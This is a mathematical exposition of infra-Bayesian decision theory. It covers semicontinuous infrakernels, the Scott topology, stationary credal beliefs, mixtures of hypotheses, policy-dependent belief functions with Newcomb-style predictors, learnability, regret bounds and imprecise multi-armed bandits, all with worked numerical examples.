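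### Sets that grow at the limit

Some natural hypotheses are discontinuous. Suppose K(x) is the point mass at outcome 0 for every x ≠ 0, and K(0) contains every distribution on the outcomes 0 and 1. A ticket that pays 1 on outcome 0 is worth 1 at every x ≠ 0 but 0 at x = 0.

This map satisfies a weaker condition called lower semicontinuity: if xₙ converges to x, then

lim inf K(xₙ)(f) ≥ K(x)(f) for every payoff f.

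Here K(xₙ)(f) is f(0) whenever xₙ ≠ 0, and K(0)(f) is the lower of f(0) and f(1). At the limit, a value may suddenly fall but not rise. The set of distributions may therefore suddenly grow but not shrink. (The literature on set-valued maps calls this upper hemicontinuity, because it looks at the set instead of its lowest value.)

Intersections of hypotheses behave this way. In the earlier example with the coloured ball, two line segments of distributions cross at a single point unless they coincide, in which case their intersection is a whole segment. As a function of the slope between the segments, the intersection is lower semicontinuous at slope 0 but not continuous.

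If every value of a map is a single probability distribution, semicontinuity already implies continuity. The expectation of −f is minus the expectation of f, so if neither expectation can jump up at the limit, neither can jump down. A jump is possible only if the belief at the limit has Knightian uncertainty.

We can see the condition in the graph of K, the set of all pairs of an input x and a member of K(x). In the example, let p be the probability of outcome 1. With b = 0, the graph consists of the horizontal line p = 0 and the vertical segment from p = 0 to p = 1 at x = 0. To see that this set is closed, suppose points (xₙ, pₙ) of the graph converge to (x, p). If x is not 0, then pₙ is eventually 0, so p = 0. If x = 0, any p from 0 to 1 is allowed. The graph is still closed when we include the larger values of b.

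Exchanging the two beliefs makes only outcome 0 possible at x = 0 and allows every distribution elsewhere. The set of allowed distributions now shrinks at x = 0. The points (1/n, 1) lie in the new graph, but their limit (0, 1) does not, so the graph is not closed.

A one-sided version of the squared metric measures only the direction that matters here:

d_S(h, h′) = the largest value of max(h′(f) − h(f), 0) / max(1, Li(f), ‖f‖²)

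over all bounded Lipschitz payoffs f. It is the largest amount by which h undershoots h′, after scaling. For credal sets, it is the largest distance from a member of the first set to the nearest member of the second, so the Hausdorff distance is the larger of d_S(h, h′) and d_S(h′, h).

Let the outcomes 0 and 1 be at distance 1, and take some x ≠ 0. The value of f under K(x) is f(0), which is never below its value under K(0), the lower of f(0) and f(1), so d_S(K(x), K(0)) = 0. The value under K(0) is lower than the value under K(x) by f(0) − f(1) when this is positive. This difference is at most the Lipschitz constant of f, and the function with f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0 reaches the bound, so d_S(K(0), K(x)) = 1. The one-sided distance satisfies the triangle inequality, but it is not a metric because it is asymmetric and can be 0 between different beliefs.

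### The Scott topology on beliefs

The topology behind this distance is the Scott topology on inframeasures, ordered by their values. An inframeasure with higher values corresponds to a smaller set, so moving up in this order means gaining information. Scott-open sets are defined as for payoffs.

The coin beliefs with ranges from 0.5 − 1/n to 0.6 narrow, as n grows, to the range from 0.5 to 0.6. The property "the heads ticket is worth more than 0.4" holds at the limit and from n = 11 on, and it defines a Scott-open set. The property "the heads ticket is worth at least 0.5" does not define one, because it holds at the limit but for no n. If a belief has a Scott-open property, any sequence of beliefs that narrows to it has the property after finitely many steps.

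Appel showed that the balls of the one-sided distance, the sets of all h with d_S(h, h′) < ε, generate this topology. Theorem 8 of the corrected theory lists five equivalent conditions on a map K from a Polish space of inputs to inframeasures:

1. K is continuous when the space of inframeasures has the Scott topology.
2. If xₙ converges to x, then d_S(K(xₙ), K(x)) converges to 0.
3. If xₙ converges to x and the payoffs fₙ converge strictly to f, then lim inf K(xₙ)(fₙ) ≥ K(x)(f).
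4. K is lower semicontinuous for each fixed payoff and, for every compact set C of inputs and every number b\*, the beliefs K(x) with x in C and K(x)(0) ≤ b\* share compact almost-supports.
5. The same beliefs share compact almost-supports, and the graph of K is closed.

The infinite inframeasure ⊥ needs separate treatment, as it did in the squared metric. With a single outcome, let K(1/n)(t) = t + n and K(0) = ⊥. Every value of K(1/n) grows to infinity with n, so K is continuous in the Scott topology, but d_S(K(1/n), K(0)) is infinite for every n. The second condition should therefore require K(xₙ)(0) to grow to infinity if K(x) is ⊥. For the same reason, balls centred on ⊥ cannot be among those that generate the topology.

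The fourth condition is stronger than necessary, because lower semicontinuity for each payoff already implies the shared almost-supports. To prove this, let xₙ converge to x within C, with K(xₙ)(0) ≤ b\*, let bounded losses gₙ decrease to 0, and fix M ≥ 1. For n ≥ k, monotonicity gives K(xₙ)(−Mgₙ) ≥ K(xₙ)(−Mgₖ). By lower semicontinuity, for any ε > 0 the right side is above K(x)(−Mgₖ) − ε for all large n. For large k, K(x)(−Mgₖ) is close to K(x)(0), which is at least 0. A loss of Mgₙ therefore lowers the value of the payoff 0 by at most about b\*. Because K(xₙ) is concave, gₙ lowers it by at most 1/M of that. Since M is arbitrary, the effect of gₙ tends to 0. The convergence is uniform over these beliefs, since otherwise some sequence of inputs in C would contradict what we just showed. By Nendel's theorem on families of functionals, the beliefs then share compact almost-supports.

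A closed graph is not enough in general. Let K(1/n) be certainty that the outcome is n, and let K(0) be certainty that it is 0. The graph is closed because the point masses at 1, 2, 3 and so on have no limit point. But a ticket that pays 1 on outcome 0 is worth 0 at each input 1/n and 1 at input 0, so its value jumps up at 0. A closed graph is enough when the outcome space is compact.

### Payoffs that computers can approximate from below

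Lower semicontinuity causes a problem for combined beliefs. If K is only lower semicontinuous, so is the function x ↦ K(x)(f(x, ·)), but h is defined only for continuous payoffs. Appel's March 2021 work on domain theory gives a way to avoid this problem.

Every lower-semicontinuous function on a metric space that is bounded below is the limit of an increasing sequence of bounded continuous functions, so we can define the function's value under h as the limit of the values of that sequence. For the ticket on outcome 0 in the example, the function is 1 for x ≠ 0 and 0 at x = 0, and the payoffs min(1, n|x|) increase to it. If x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, these payoffs have expectation 1 − 1/(2n), which tends to 1, so the ticket is worth 1. If x is certain to be 0, the payoffs are all worth 0, and so is the ticket.

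Diffractor (2021), in *Infra-Domain proofs 1*, proved that this extended class of payoffs, the lower-semicontinuous functions with lower bounds, is closed under increasing limits. The limit is lower-semicontinuous because the set where it exceeds a number t is the union of the open sets where the functions in the sequence exceed t, and a union of open sets is open.

The domain-theory work also extended inframeasures to outcome spaces that are far from Polish. In domain theory, a point can be a partly finished computation, such as a program that has printed the first six bits of an endless sequence. Printing another bit moves the computation up in the information order. Appel defined beliefs over such spaces and showed that the beliefs over a suitable domain form another suitable domain. A program could therefore use "beliefs about" to build new data types, including types defined in terms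 of themselves. He presented this as indirect evidence that inframeasures could be implemented in a language such as Haskell, which he did not know.

### Infinitely many steps

An environment that runs forever needs an infinite sequence of infrakernels. The kernel Kₙ takes the history x₀, …, xₙ and returns a belief about xₙ₊₁. Combining the first n kernels gives a belief about a finite history. Whether these beliefs have a limit over the whole infinite history depends on how the kernels behave together.

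In December 2020 Appel proved that they do if every Kₙ is an infrakernel and assigns each constant payoff that constant as its value. He later weakened these requirements to five conditions on each step.

| Condition on each kernel | What it is for |
|---|---|
| For each payoff, the value is lower semicontinuous in the history | Earlier steps can evaluate the result of later ones |
| Each belief is 1-Lipschitz | If each step multiplied mass by 1.1, the total after 100 steps would be about 13,800 |
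| For every compact set of histories and every ε, the beliefs share a compact ε-almost-support | Outcomes do not drift off to infinity |
| A constant payoff c is worth at least c | If a payoff of 1 were worth only 0.9 at each step, it would be worth about 0.35 after ten steps |
| If payoffs are restricted to values from 0 to 1, the constant payoff 1 is worth exactly 1 | Values stay between 0 and 1 |

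The almost-supports in this theorem are of the 2020 kind, with an error proportional to the size of the change in the payoff.

If each step had an error of 0.01, the errors could add up over a long history until the bound was useless. Appel therefore divides a fixed error ε among the steps. Starting from a compact set of initial states, he chooses a compact set C₁ that is an ε/2-almost-support for the first step. He then chooses a compact set C₂ that is an ε/4-almost-support for the second step after every history in the sets already chosen, and so on. The errors add up to at most ε. The product C₁ × C₂ × … is compact because any sequence of histories in it has a subsequence that converges at every step.

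For example, let the state be a natural number that starts at 0 and never decreases. At each step, the agent knows only that the chance of an increase by more than m is at most 1/2ᵐ. With ε = 0.01, we can allow an increase of 8 at the first step, 9 at the second, 10 at the third and so on. If no increase exceeds its limit, the states stay at or below 8, 17, 27 and so on. The chance that any increase ever exceeds its limit is at most 1/2⁸ + 1/2⁹ + 1/2¹⁰ + … = 1/2⁷, or about 0.008, for every distribution over histories that the hypothesis permits. If we allowed an increase of 8 at every step instead, the same bound would exceed 1 after 256 steps.

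Appel values a payoff f on infinite histories by cutting the history off after n steps, assuming the worst continuation from a sequence of compact sets, and letting n grow. Compactness is necessary here too. Suppose x is in [0, 1], the next outcome is a natural number k, and f(x, k) = max(0, 1 − kx). The worst case over the compact set {0, …, N} is max(0, 1 − Nx), which is continuous in x. The worst case over all k is 1 at x = 0 and 0 everywhere else, which is not even lower semicontinuous.

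With the compact sets chosen above, the value at a later cutoff is never more than 4ε‖f‖ below the value at an earlier one, so the values cannot keep oscillating by more than that. Any other choice of compact sets gives the same limit, because f is uniformly continuous on compact sets and two histories that agree for a long time are close. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the values either converge or grow to infinity. They grow to infinity if, for example, each step adds a guaranteed bonus of 1, and the limit is then ⊥.

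### A belief that another step leaves unchanged

An ordinary Markov chain often settles into a stationary distribution, one that stays the same after another step. Appel proved a version of this for crisp infrakernels K from a space X to itself. Let the metric on X be complete, with no two states more than 1 apart, and suppose that some c < 1 satisfies

Hausdorff distance between K(x) and K(x′) ≤ c · d(x, x′) for all x and x′.

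Then exactly one crisp infradistribution is stationary, and applying K repeatedly to any crisp starting belief leads to it.

Suppose there are two states, 0 and 1, at distance 1. From state 0 the chance of being in state 1 at the next step lies in [0.1, 0.3], and from state 1 it lies in [0.5, 0.8]. The lower endpoints are 0.4 apart and the upper endpoints 0.5 apart, so the Hausdorff distance between the ranges is 0.5, and we can take c = 0.5.

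If the current chance of state 1 is p, its chance at the next step is at least 0.1(1 − p) + 0.5p = 0.1 + 0.4p and at most 0.3(1 − p) + 0.8p = 0.3 + 0.5p. Both expressions increase with p, so a range [a, b] for p becomes [0.1 + 0.4a, 0.3 + 0.5b].

| Step | Starting from complete ignorance | Starting from certainty of state 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 0] |
| 1 | [0.1, 0.8] | [0.1, 0.3] |
| 2 | [0.14, 0.7] | [0.14, 0.45] |
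| 3 | [0.156, 0.65] | [0.156, 0.525] |
| Limit | [1/6, 3/5] | [1/6, 3/5] |

The endpoints of the limit solve a = 0.1 + 0.4a and b = 0.3 + 0.5b. If we start from complete ignorance, the distance to the limit is initially 0.4 and halves at every step, so it is below 0.0004 after ten steps. The chances of moving may change at each step within their ranges, so a single stationary distribution may not describe the process. The probability of state 1 still ends up within the limit range or arbitrarily close to it.

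To prove the theorem, we show that one step multiplies the distance between any two crisp beliefs by at most c. *LBIT Proofs 7* does this by moving probability from one distribution to the other over the least total distance and choosing nearby members of K(x) and K(x′), which takes several approximation and selection theorems. The functional form gives a shorter proof. For any payoff f that the KR metric allows, let g(x) = K(x)(f). By the assumption on K, g is Lipschitz with constant c. Since no two states are more than 1 apart, g varies by at most c, so after subtracting a constant and dividing by c it is also a payoff that the KR metric allows (if c = 0, g is constant and there is nothing to prove). The values h(g) and h′(g) for two crisp beliefs h and h′ therefore differ by at most c times the distance between h and h′, and these are the values that h and h′ give to f after one more step.

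Banach's fixed-point theorem now gives a unique stationary belief. The distance between successive beliefs after n steps is at most a constant times cⁿ, so the beliefs form a Cauchy sequence. Since X is complete, the space of distributions is complete under the KR metric, and the space of compact convex sets of distributions is complete under the Hausdorff distance. The sequence therefore converges to a belief that another step leaves unchanged. There is only one such belief, because a step would bring two different ones closer together while leaving both unchanged, which is impossible.

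Without completeness, the limit may be missing. On the interval (0, 1], let K(x) be certainty that the next state is x/2. Under the usual distance, each step halves all distances, but the states approach 0, which is not in the space, and no belief is stationary. Under a complete metric with the same topology, such as |1/x − 1/y| capped at 1, a step can double distances, so the theorem does not apply.

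The 2022 correction does not affect this theorem, because the old and new metrics both equal the Hausdorff distance on crisp beliefs. If there are finitely many states, all at distance 1 from each other, the assumption that c is below 1 requires only that for any two states x and x′, every distribution in K(x) overlaps with some distribution in K(x′). A process that always switches between two states violates this condition. It turns the range [a, b] into [1 − b, 1 − a], so certainty of state 0 alternates forever with certainty of state 1, and every range centred on 0.5 is stationary.

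## Priors over hypotheses and learning in the long run

As in the earlier coin mixtures, a learner with a prior over infradistributions values a bet at the weighted average of the bet's worst-case values:

h(f) = ζ₁h₁(f) + ζ₂h₂(f) + …,

where the weights ζᵢ are nonnegative and add up to 1.

One justification for putting probabilities on hypotheses but not on the distributions inside them starts from a learner whose prior covers hypotheses too complex to compute with. The learner can replace each of these with a vaguer hypothesis that is true whenever the original is. Each vaguer hypothesis keeps the original's weight, but the learner has no weights for the distributions inside it.

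### When an infinite mixture is an infradistribution

Let Lᵢ be the Lipschitz constant of hᵢ. Appel's 2020 condition for a countable mixture is that the average Lipschitz constant ζ₁L₁ + ζ₂L₂ + … is finite.

This rules out mixtures like the earlier one in which the value of a losing bet diverged. Whether a mixture diverges depends on the weights as well as the hypotheses. With one possible outcome, let hᵢ(t) = min(t, 2ⁱt) for i = 1, 2, 3, …, which has Lipschitz constant 2ⁱ. With weights 1/2ⁱ, the average Lipschitz constant is infinite, and the mixture's value for a loss of 1 is −1 − 1 − 1 − …, which diverges. With weights 3/4ⁱ, the average Lipschitz constant is 3, and the mixture is min(t, 3t).

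If the average is a finite number L, the series for h(f) converges, and h is Lipschitz with constant L. h also has compact almost-support. For any ε > 0, there is an N such that the hypotheses after the first N together contribute less than ε/2 to the average. Each of the first N has a compact ε/2-almost-support. Because the weights add up to at most 1, the union of these N sets is a compact ε-almost-support of the mixture.

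The condition is also necessary, even when every bet has a finite value. Suppose hypothesis i has weight 1/2ⁱ, counts losses at face value up to i, and counts each further unit of loss 2ⁱ times. Any given loss reaches the steep part of only finitely many hypotheses, so its value under the mixture is finite. But beyond a loss of k, each further unit lowers the mixture's value by more than k, so the mixture is not Lipschitz. In general, the Lipschitz constant of an infradistribution is the rate at which its value falls under very large constant losses, and the mixture's rate is the weighted average of the hypotheses' rates.

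In the set form, a mixture consists of all sums ζ₁M₁ + ζ₂M₂ + …, with one point Mᵢ from each hypothesis. The hardest part of Appel's August 2020 proof is showing that this set is closed. If a sequence of sums converges, the constants of the sums have a common bound B, so the constants of the points from hypothesis i are at most B/ζᵢ. A similar bound holds for their positive mass. The points from each hypothesis therefore stay in a compact set, which is larger for less likely hypotheses. Taking nested subsequences then makes the points from every hypothesis converge.

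Part of the constant can still be lost when we take the limit for each hypothesis separately. Suppose the nth sum takes a constant of 1/ζₙ from hypothesis n and 0 from every other hypothesis. Each sum then has the constant 1, but the constants from any single hypothesis converge to 0, so the limit of the sums has a b that is 1 higher than that of the sum of the limits. The limit of the sums still belongs to the mixture, because upper completeness allows us to raise b.

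### How an observation changes the weights

In ordinary Bayesian updating, we multiply the weight of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to the observation, then rescale. Appel and Kosoy proved that the same rule holds for infradistributions if we replace the probability with the difference between the worst-case values of two bets. Both bets pay g if the observation does not occur. If it does occur, one pays 1 and the other pays 0.

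For a coin whose chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.6, the substitute for the probability of heads depends on g, which is what the agent would have received after tails. If g = 0, the substitute is 0.3. If g = 1, it is the difference in value between a bet that always pays 1 and a bet that pays 1 only on tails, which is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. For the range from 0.7 to 0.9, the substitute is 0.7 if g = 0 and 0.9 if g = 1. A learner that gives both ranges weight one half and then sees heads should lower the weight of the first range to 0.3 if g = 0, but only to 0.6/1.5 = 0.4 if g = 1. If the new weights did not depend on g, the agent's choices after the observation could contradict its original plan.

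### A prior on a continuum of hypotheses

We may also want to give a learner a prior over a continuum of hypotheses, such as all possible ranges for the coin. Appel's definition covers only countable lists of hypotheses. No proof for the continuous case seems to have been published, but we can derive one from his later results. The corrected theory suits this purpose because all its inframeasures are 1-Lipschitz, so their average Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

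Let ζ be a probability distribution on the space of inframeasures over a Polish space X. Suppose that ζ gives no weight to the infinite inframeasure ⊥ and that h(0) has a finite average under ζ. The mixture assigns to each payoff f the average of h(f) under ζ. This average exists and is finite because h(f) depends continuously on h and differs from h(0) by at most ‖f‖. Averaging preserves concavity, monotonicity, the 1-Lipschitz property and the condition h(0) ≥ 0. It remains to show that the mixture is continuous in the strict topology, which requires a compact almost-support for each bet size r and error ε.

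1. The space of inframeasures other than ⊥ is Polish, so some compact set of them has prior probability at least 1 − ε/(4r).
2. By the infra-Prokhorov theorem, the members of this compact set share a compact set C of outcomes. If two payoffs between −r and r agree on C, their values under every member differ by at most ε/2.
3. Under any other inframeasure, the two values differ by at most 2r, because the inframeasure is 1-Lipschitz. These inframeasures have total weight at most ε/(4r), so they add at most ε/2 to the average difference.

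The values under the mixture therefore differ by at most ε, and the mixture is an inframeasure.

For example, suppose the outcome is a natural number and each hypothesis is the set of all distributions with mean at most λ, where λ has an exponential prior with mean 10. No finite set of outcomes has high probability under all these hypotheses, because λ can be arbitrarily large. For bets with payoffs between −1 and 1 and an error of 0.01, we can ignore the hypotheses with λ above 60, which have a total weight of about 0.0025. Under the others, numbers above 24,000 have probability at most 60/24,000 = 0.0025 by Markov's inequality. Changing a bet's payoffs on those numbers therefore changes its value by at most 2 × 0.0025 + 2 × 0.0025 = 0.01.

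A second proof avoids Appel's unpublished theorems. If payoffs fₙ converge strictly to f, then h(fₙ) converges to h(f) for every hypothesis h. All these values lie within a fixed distance of h(0), which has a finite average, so the averages converge too by the dominated convergence theorem. Nendel's theorem shows that sequences are enough to test the continuity of monotone functionals, so the average is strictly continuous. This proof is shorter, but it does not construct the set C.

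The average of h(0) matters because h(0) is the guaranteed bonus under hypothesis h. If hypothesis i has a bonus of 2ⁱ and weight 1/2ⁱ, the average bonus is infinite, as in the St Petersburg paradox, and the mixture is ⊥. An agent with this prior would give every bet the value ∞ and have no reason to prefer one to another.

Bonuses also affect whether similar priors give similar mixtures. If the values h(0) have a common bound and priors ζₙ converge weakly to ζ, the mixed value of every payoff converges, so the mixtures converge in the infra-topology. Without a common bound, this can fail. Let ζₙ give weight 1/n to a hypothesis with a bonus of n and the rest to a hypothesis with no bonus. These priors converge to certainty that there is no bonus, but each mixture has an average bonus of 1.

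### Policies and belief functions

An agent alternates between taking actions and receiving observations. A policy specifies the agent's next action after each finite history. We assume finitely many actions and observations are possible at each step.

Diffractor and Vanessa use only deterministic policies. Allowing randomised policies would mean assuming that the agent has a source of random bits that the environment can neither read nor influence. A deterministic agent can still consult a random number generator, but the generator is then part of the environment, and the agent can have hypotheses in which the generator is biased or insecure.

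If we define a hypothesis as a set of environments, different hypotheses can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose the agent goes left or right and then sees a red or a green light, and a set contains one environment that always shows red and another that always shows green. We can add a third that shows red after left and green after right without changing any worst-case value, because it behaves like the first environment if the agent goes left and like the second if the agent goes right.

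The theory therefore uses a belief function Θ, which assigns each policy π a set Θ(π) of a-measures on the histories that can occur under π. The value of π is the agent's worst-case utility over Θ(π). A belief function can also describe environments that respond to the policy itself, such as one that contains a predictor of the agent's behaviour.

Two policies are close if they first differ only after a long history. The space of policies is compact. For each finite history there are finitely many possible actions, so any sequence of policies has a subsequence that eventually settles on one action after that history. There are countably many finite histories, so a diagonal argument over nested subsequences gives a single subsequence that converges to a limit policy.

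### Continuity in the policy

Appel and Kosoy's 2020 definition requires Θ(π) to change continuously with π in the Hausdorff distance, so changing what the policy does in the distant future has little effect on what happens now.

Newcomb's problem illustrates what the condition excludes. A predictor fills a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a second, smaller prize. Suppose the game repeats forever. The condition allows the predictor to base its decision on the agent's choices in the next 100 rounds, because changing the policy in round one million then affects nothing before round 999,900. It excludes a predictor that fills the box only if the agent will take the closed box alone in every future round, because an agent that will deviate just once, in round one million, would find the box empty today.

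The definition applies the Hausdorff distance only to a-measures below a fixed bound on mass plus b, because upper completion in the August 2020 setting adds measures of arbitrarily large mass. If two policies lead to histories at distance 0.001, their sets contain point masses of one million on those histories, and these point masses are about 1,000 apart. The minimal points all lie below the bound, so leaving out the rest does not change any value. When payoffs can be any size, upper completion only raises b, so this problem does not arise.

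A set of ordinary environments always gives a continuous belief function, as we saw for credal sets. An infinite set of environments that respond to the policy needs an extra assumption. For every ε, there must be a single time n such that, in every environment in the set, switching between policies that agree up to n changes the probabilities at any early step by at most ε.

Under this condition, worst-case value is continuous in the policy. Since the space of policies is compact, an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function. The proof section to *An Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* proves this for credal sets and extends it to priors over hypotheses. Averaging the worst-case values over a prior preserves continuity because they lie between 0 and 1, so the optimal policies for a prior form a nonempty closed set.

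Lower semicontinuity was enough for many results about infrakernels, but here it doesn't guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Suppose a predictor offers the agent 1 in every round if the agent will refuse the offer at some point. If the agent will never refuse, it has Knightian uncertainty about whether the predictor offers 1 in every round or nothing at all. With discount factor γ and rounds numbered from 0, refusing only in round n is worth 1 − (1 − γ)γⁿ. This value rises toward 1 as n grows, but never refusing has a worst-case value of 0, so no policy is optimal. Hausdorff-continuity rules out this example because the set of possible histories grows suddenly at the limit policy of never refusing, which lower semicontinuity allows.

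### A topology for impossible predictions

We can describe a predictor directly with a belief function, or with a set of ordinary environments. Each environment has a fixed prediction, and an agent that proves the prediction wrong receives an infinite reward, which Appel and Kosoy call Nirvana. Since the agent evaluates each policy by its worst case, a wrong prediction does not affect the policy's value as long as the agent has some chance of proving it wrong.

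This fails in the limit of a perfect predictor. In a version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor puts $100 in a transparent box if it expects the agent to take only that box when it sees $100 inside. Otherwise it leaves the box empty, and the agent can still collect $1 from the other box. Suppose the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes, but fills the transparent box by mistake with probability ε. If the box is full, the agent can prove the prediction wrong by taking only that box, so the environment's value is infinite for every ε > 0. At ε = 0 the box is never full, so the agent cannot prove the prediction wrong, and the value drops to $1.

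Under the KR metric, the environments converge to this limit, so taking the closure adds it to the set. Appel and Kosoy therefore defined another metric, the surmetric, which is the larger of the usual distance and γᵗ, where t is the length of the shortest history ending in Nirvana that is possible under one measure and impossible under the other. Under this metric, a measure that rules out Nirvana cannot be the limit of measures that allow it after the same short history. Completing the space adds points in which Nirvana has probability 0 but still counts as possible. In the limit of the transparent box, the wrong prediction keeps its infinite value, and the worst case still avoids that prediction.

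### Regret and learnability

Let the agent receive a reward rₙ between 0 and 1 at each step n = 0, 1, 2, …. Its utility is

U_γ = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …).

The factor 1 − γ keeps utility between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, the total weight on any fixed number of early steps approaches 0. The first 100 steps carry 63% of the total weight if γ = 0.99, but only 1% if γ = 0.9999.

The regret of a policy under a hypothesis Θ is the highest worst-case value that any policy achieves under Θ, minus the policy's own worst-case value. A class of hypotheses is learnable if there is a family of policies π_γ, one for each discount factor γ, whose regret under every hypothesis in the class tends to 0 as γ tends to 1. The choice of π_γ must not depend on which hypothesis is true.

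For example, suppose an agent predicts a sequence of bits and earns 1 for each correct prediction. Under the hypothesis that every other bit is 0, starting with the first, the best worst-case value is 1/(1 + γ), which tends to ½ as the discount factor γ tends to 1. An agent that learns a class containing this hypothesis will therefore earn an average of at least about ½ in the long run whenever the hypothesis is true, however complicated the other bits are.

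Irreversible mistakes can make even a class of two hypotheses unlearnable. Suppose the agent must choose between two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 forever and the other to a reward of 0 forever. If the good door is different under each hypothesis, every policy has regret close to 1 under one of the hypotheses when γ is close to 1. Any finite class is compact, so compactness alone does not make a class learnable.

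### Why an optimal policy learns whatever is learnable

If a countable class Θ₁, Θ₂, … is learnable and a prior gives every Θᵢ a positive weight ζᵢ, then any family of policies optimal for this prior learns the class.

Let Rᵢ(π) be the regret of π under Θᵢ at a given discount factor γ. The average regret ζ₁R₁(π) + ζ₂R₂(π) + … equals the average of the best possible values under the hypotheses minus the value of π under the mixture. The first term does not depend on π, so a policy that is optimal for the prior minimizes the average regret.

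Let π_γ be the policies that learn the class. Given ε > 0, choose N so that the hypotheses after number N have total weight below ε/2. Their regrets are at most 1, so they add less than ε/2 to the average. The regrets under the first N hypotheses all tend to 0, so for γ close enough to 1 they add less than ε/2 too. The average regret of π_γ therefore tends to 0, and so does that of the optimal policy π*_γ, which is never higher. No regret is negative, so for each hypothesis j,

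Rⱼ(π*_γ) ≤ (average regret of π_γ)/ζⱼ,

which also tends to 0.

The division by ζⱼ means that unlikely hypotheses can take much longer to learn. If the average regret is 0.0005, a hypothesis of weight 0.1 has regret at most 0.005, but the bound for a hypothesis of weight 0.001 is 0.5. If the weight is 0, there is no bound, because the hypothesis has no effect on which policies are optimal.

Appel and Kosoy state their 2020 theorem for any prior and leave the requirement of positive weights implicit, having stated it only for ordinary Bayesian learning. Their mixtures may also need rescaling, but this does not change which policies are optimal. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers the classical theory of learnability before generalising it to credal sets, and states the requirement of positive weights explicitly in its proof section. Her proof assumes that if regret does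 not tend to 0, it tends to some positive limit, but regret could also oscillate as γ approaches 1. We can close this small gap by choosing a sequence of discount factors along which regret stays above a fixed positive number. The direct proof above does not need this step.

### From a countable class to a continuum

Under a prior on a continuum, single hypotheses usually have weight 0, so we cannot divide by ζⱼ. A low average regret still limits the total weight of the hypotheses with high regret. For example, if the average is 0.0001, the hypotheses with regret above 0.01 have a total weight of at most 0.01. But this does not guarantee low regret under any particular hypothesis, and the hypotheses with high regret may change with γ.

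We could try to replace the weight of a single hypothesis with the weight of a small ball around it. This works if all hypotheses in the ball have nearly the same regret. For a fixed discount factor γ, we can choose such a ball because values depend continuously on beliefs. But as γ tends to 1, the ball may have to shrink to a point.

To see why, let two histories that first differ at step n be at distance βⁿ, for a fixed β below 1. If one history has rewards of 1 from step n on and the other has rewards of 0, their utilities differ by

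(1 − γ)(γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ + …) = γⁿ.

Two histories that first differ at step n are βⁿ apart, and their utilities differ by at most γⁿ, so the largest possible ratio of utility difference to distance is (γ/β)ⁿ. If γ ≤ β, this ratio never exceeds 1, so utility is 1-Lipschitz. If γ > β, the ratio grows without bound as n increases, so utility is not Lipschitz. For example, with β = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, histories that first differ at step 100 are less than 0.00003 apart, but their utilities can differ by about 0.37.

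For each fixed γ, utility is still continuous, because γⁿ tends to 0 as n grows. But there is no common modulus of continuity, meaning a single bound, valid for all γ, on how close two histories must be for their utilities to differ by at most ε. For any fixed n, γⁿ approaches 1 as γ does, so histories at any given small distance can differ in utility by almost the full range from 0 to 1.

Setting β = γ makes utility 1-Lipschitz for every γ, but the distances change with the discount factor. As γ approaches 1, the distance between any two different histories approaches 1. For sequences of bits with γ = 0.99, a ball of radius ½ contains only sequences that share their first 69 bits, so we need 2⁶⁹ balls to cover the space, and with γ = 0.999 we need 2⁶⁹³. The space is compact for every γ, but no single bound on the number of balls holds for all γ.

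Suppose an agent predicts an infinite bit sequence, seeing each bit after predicting it, and each possible sequence is a hypothesis. If two sequences first differ at step n, their histories agree before step n under every policy, so the corresponding beliefs are at most βⁿ apart. The class of these hypotheses is therefore compact.

The set of sequences with finitely many 1s is countable, and its members come arbitrarily close to every other sequence. An agent can learn this set by listing its sequences and always predicting according to the first one on the list that agrees with all the bits so far. If the true sequence is number j, the agent makes at most j − 1 mistakes, so its regret is at most (j − 1)(1 − γ), which tends to 0 as γ tends to 1.

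The class of all bit sequences is not learnable. If a fair coin determines the bits, every prediction is correct with probability ½, so the average regret of any policy is ½ for every γ. If some family of policies learned the class, its regret would tend to 0 for each sequence. Since regrets are at most 1, its average regret would also tend to 0, which contradicts the average of ½. Every ball around a sequence contains learnable sequences from arbitrarily far down the list, so no ball has a common bound on the number of mistakes the agent may need to make.

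## Bandit problems with unknown credal sets: what regret bounds assume

Learnability in the limit, as the discount factor tends to 1, does not bound how long learning will take. Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, bounds the regret after a fixed number of rounds for bandit problems, where the agent chooses one of several options, called arms, in each round. Each round starts afresh, so no mistake is irreversible.

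Each arm has a fixed credal set of outcome distributions, which the agent does not know. After the agent picks an arm, an adversary picks a distribution from that arm's set, and the agent sees an outcome drawn from it. The adversary represents everything the hypothesis leaves unspecified, and its choice may depend on the whole history and the current arm.

The regret after N rounds is N times the highest worst-case value of any arm, minus the lowest expected total reward that the adversary can force on the agent.

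### Two arms with unknown intervals

Suppose a win gives a reward of 1. Under the first hypothesis, arm A wins with probability in [0.4, 0.7] and arm B with probability in [0.5, 0.6]. Under the second, the intervals are swapped. The best worst-case expected reward is 0.5 per round under both hypotheses, so the benchmark over 1,000 rounds is 500. An agent that always plays A has expected regret 100 under the first hypothesis, because the adversary can keep A's win probability at 0.4.

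A better rule is to play A until its wins fall 50 short of half the rounds played, then switch to B permanently. Under the first hypothesis, A falls at most 50 wins short before the switch, and B guarantees 0.5 per round afterwards. Under the second, A's chance of winning is never below 0.5. The probability of a shortfall of 50 is then at most 0.7% by the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of random payoffs strays far from the sum of their expectations. If the switch does happen, each round of B adds at most 0.1 to the regret, so the expected regret is below 1.

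For N rounds, we can set the permitted shortfall to √(N ln N / 2). Over a million rounds, the regret is then at most about 2,630, while always playing A could lead to a regret of 100,000.

If the adversary gives both arms a 0.55 chance of winning in every round, the agent never finds out which hypothesis is true. But it still expects 550 wins in 1,000 rounds, so not knowing adds nothing to its regret.

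With finitely many arms, algorithms for adversarial bandits already achieve regret of order √N for any credal sets. But their bounds grow with the number of arms, so a regret bound for infinitely many arms requires some structure linking the arms.

### Credal sets cut out by equations

In one of Kosoy's examples, a city sets the durations of its traffic lights each day, and the residents of one neighbourhood drive to the beach or the cinema. The expected total number of trips is an unknown constant, but the split between beach and cinema varies unpredictably and may depend on the lights. Each hypothesis is then an equation that sets expected beach trips plus expected cinema trips equal to some number.

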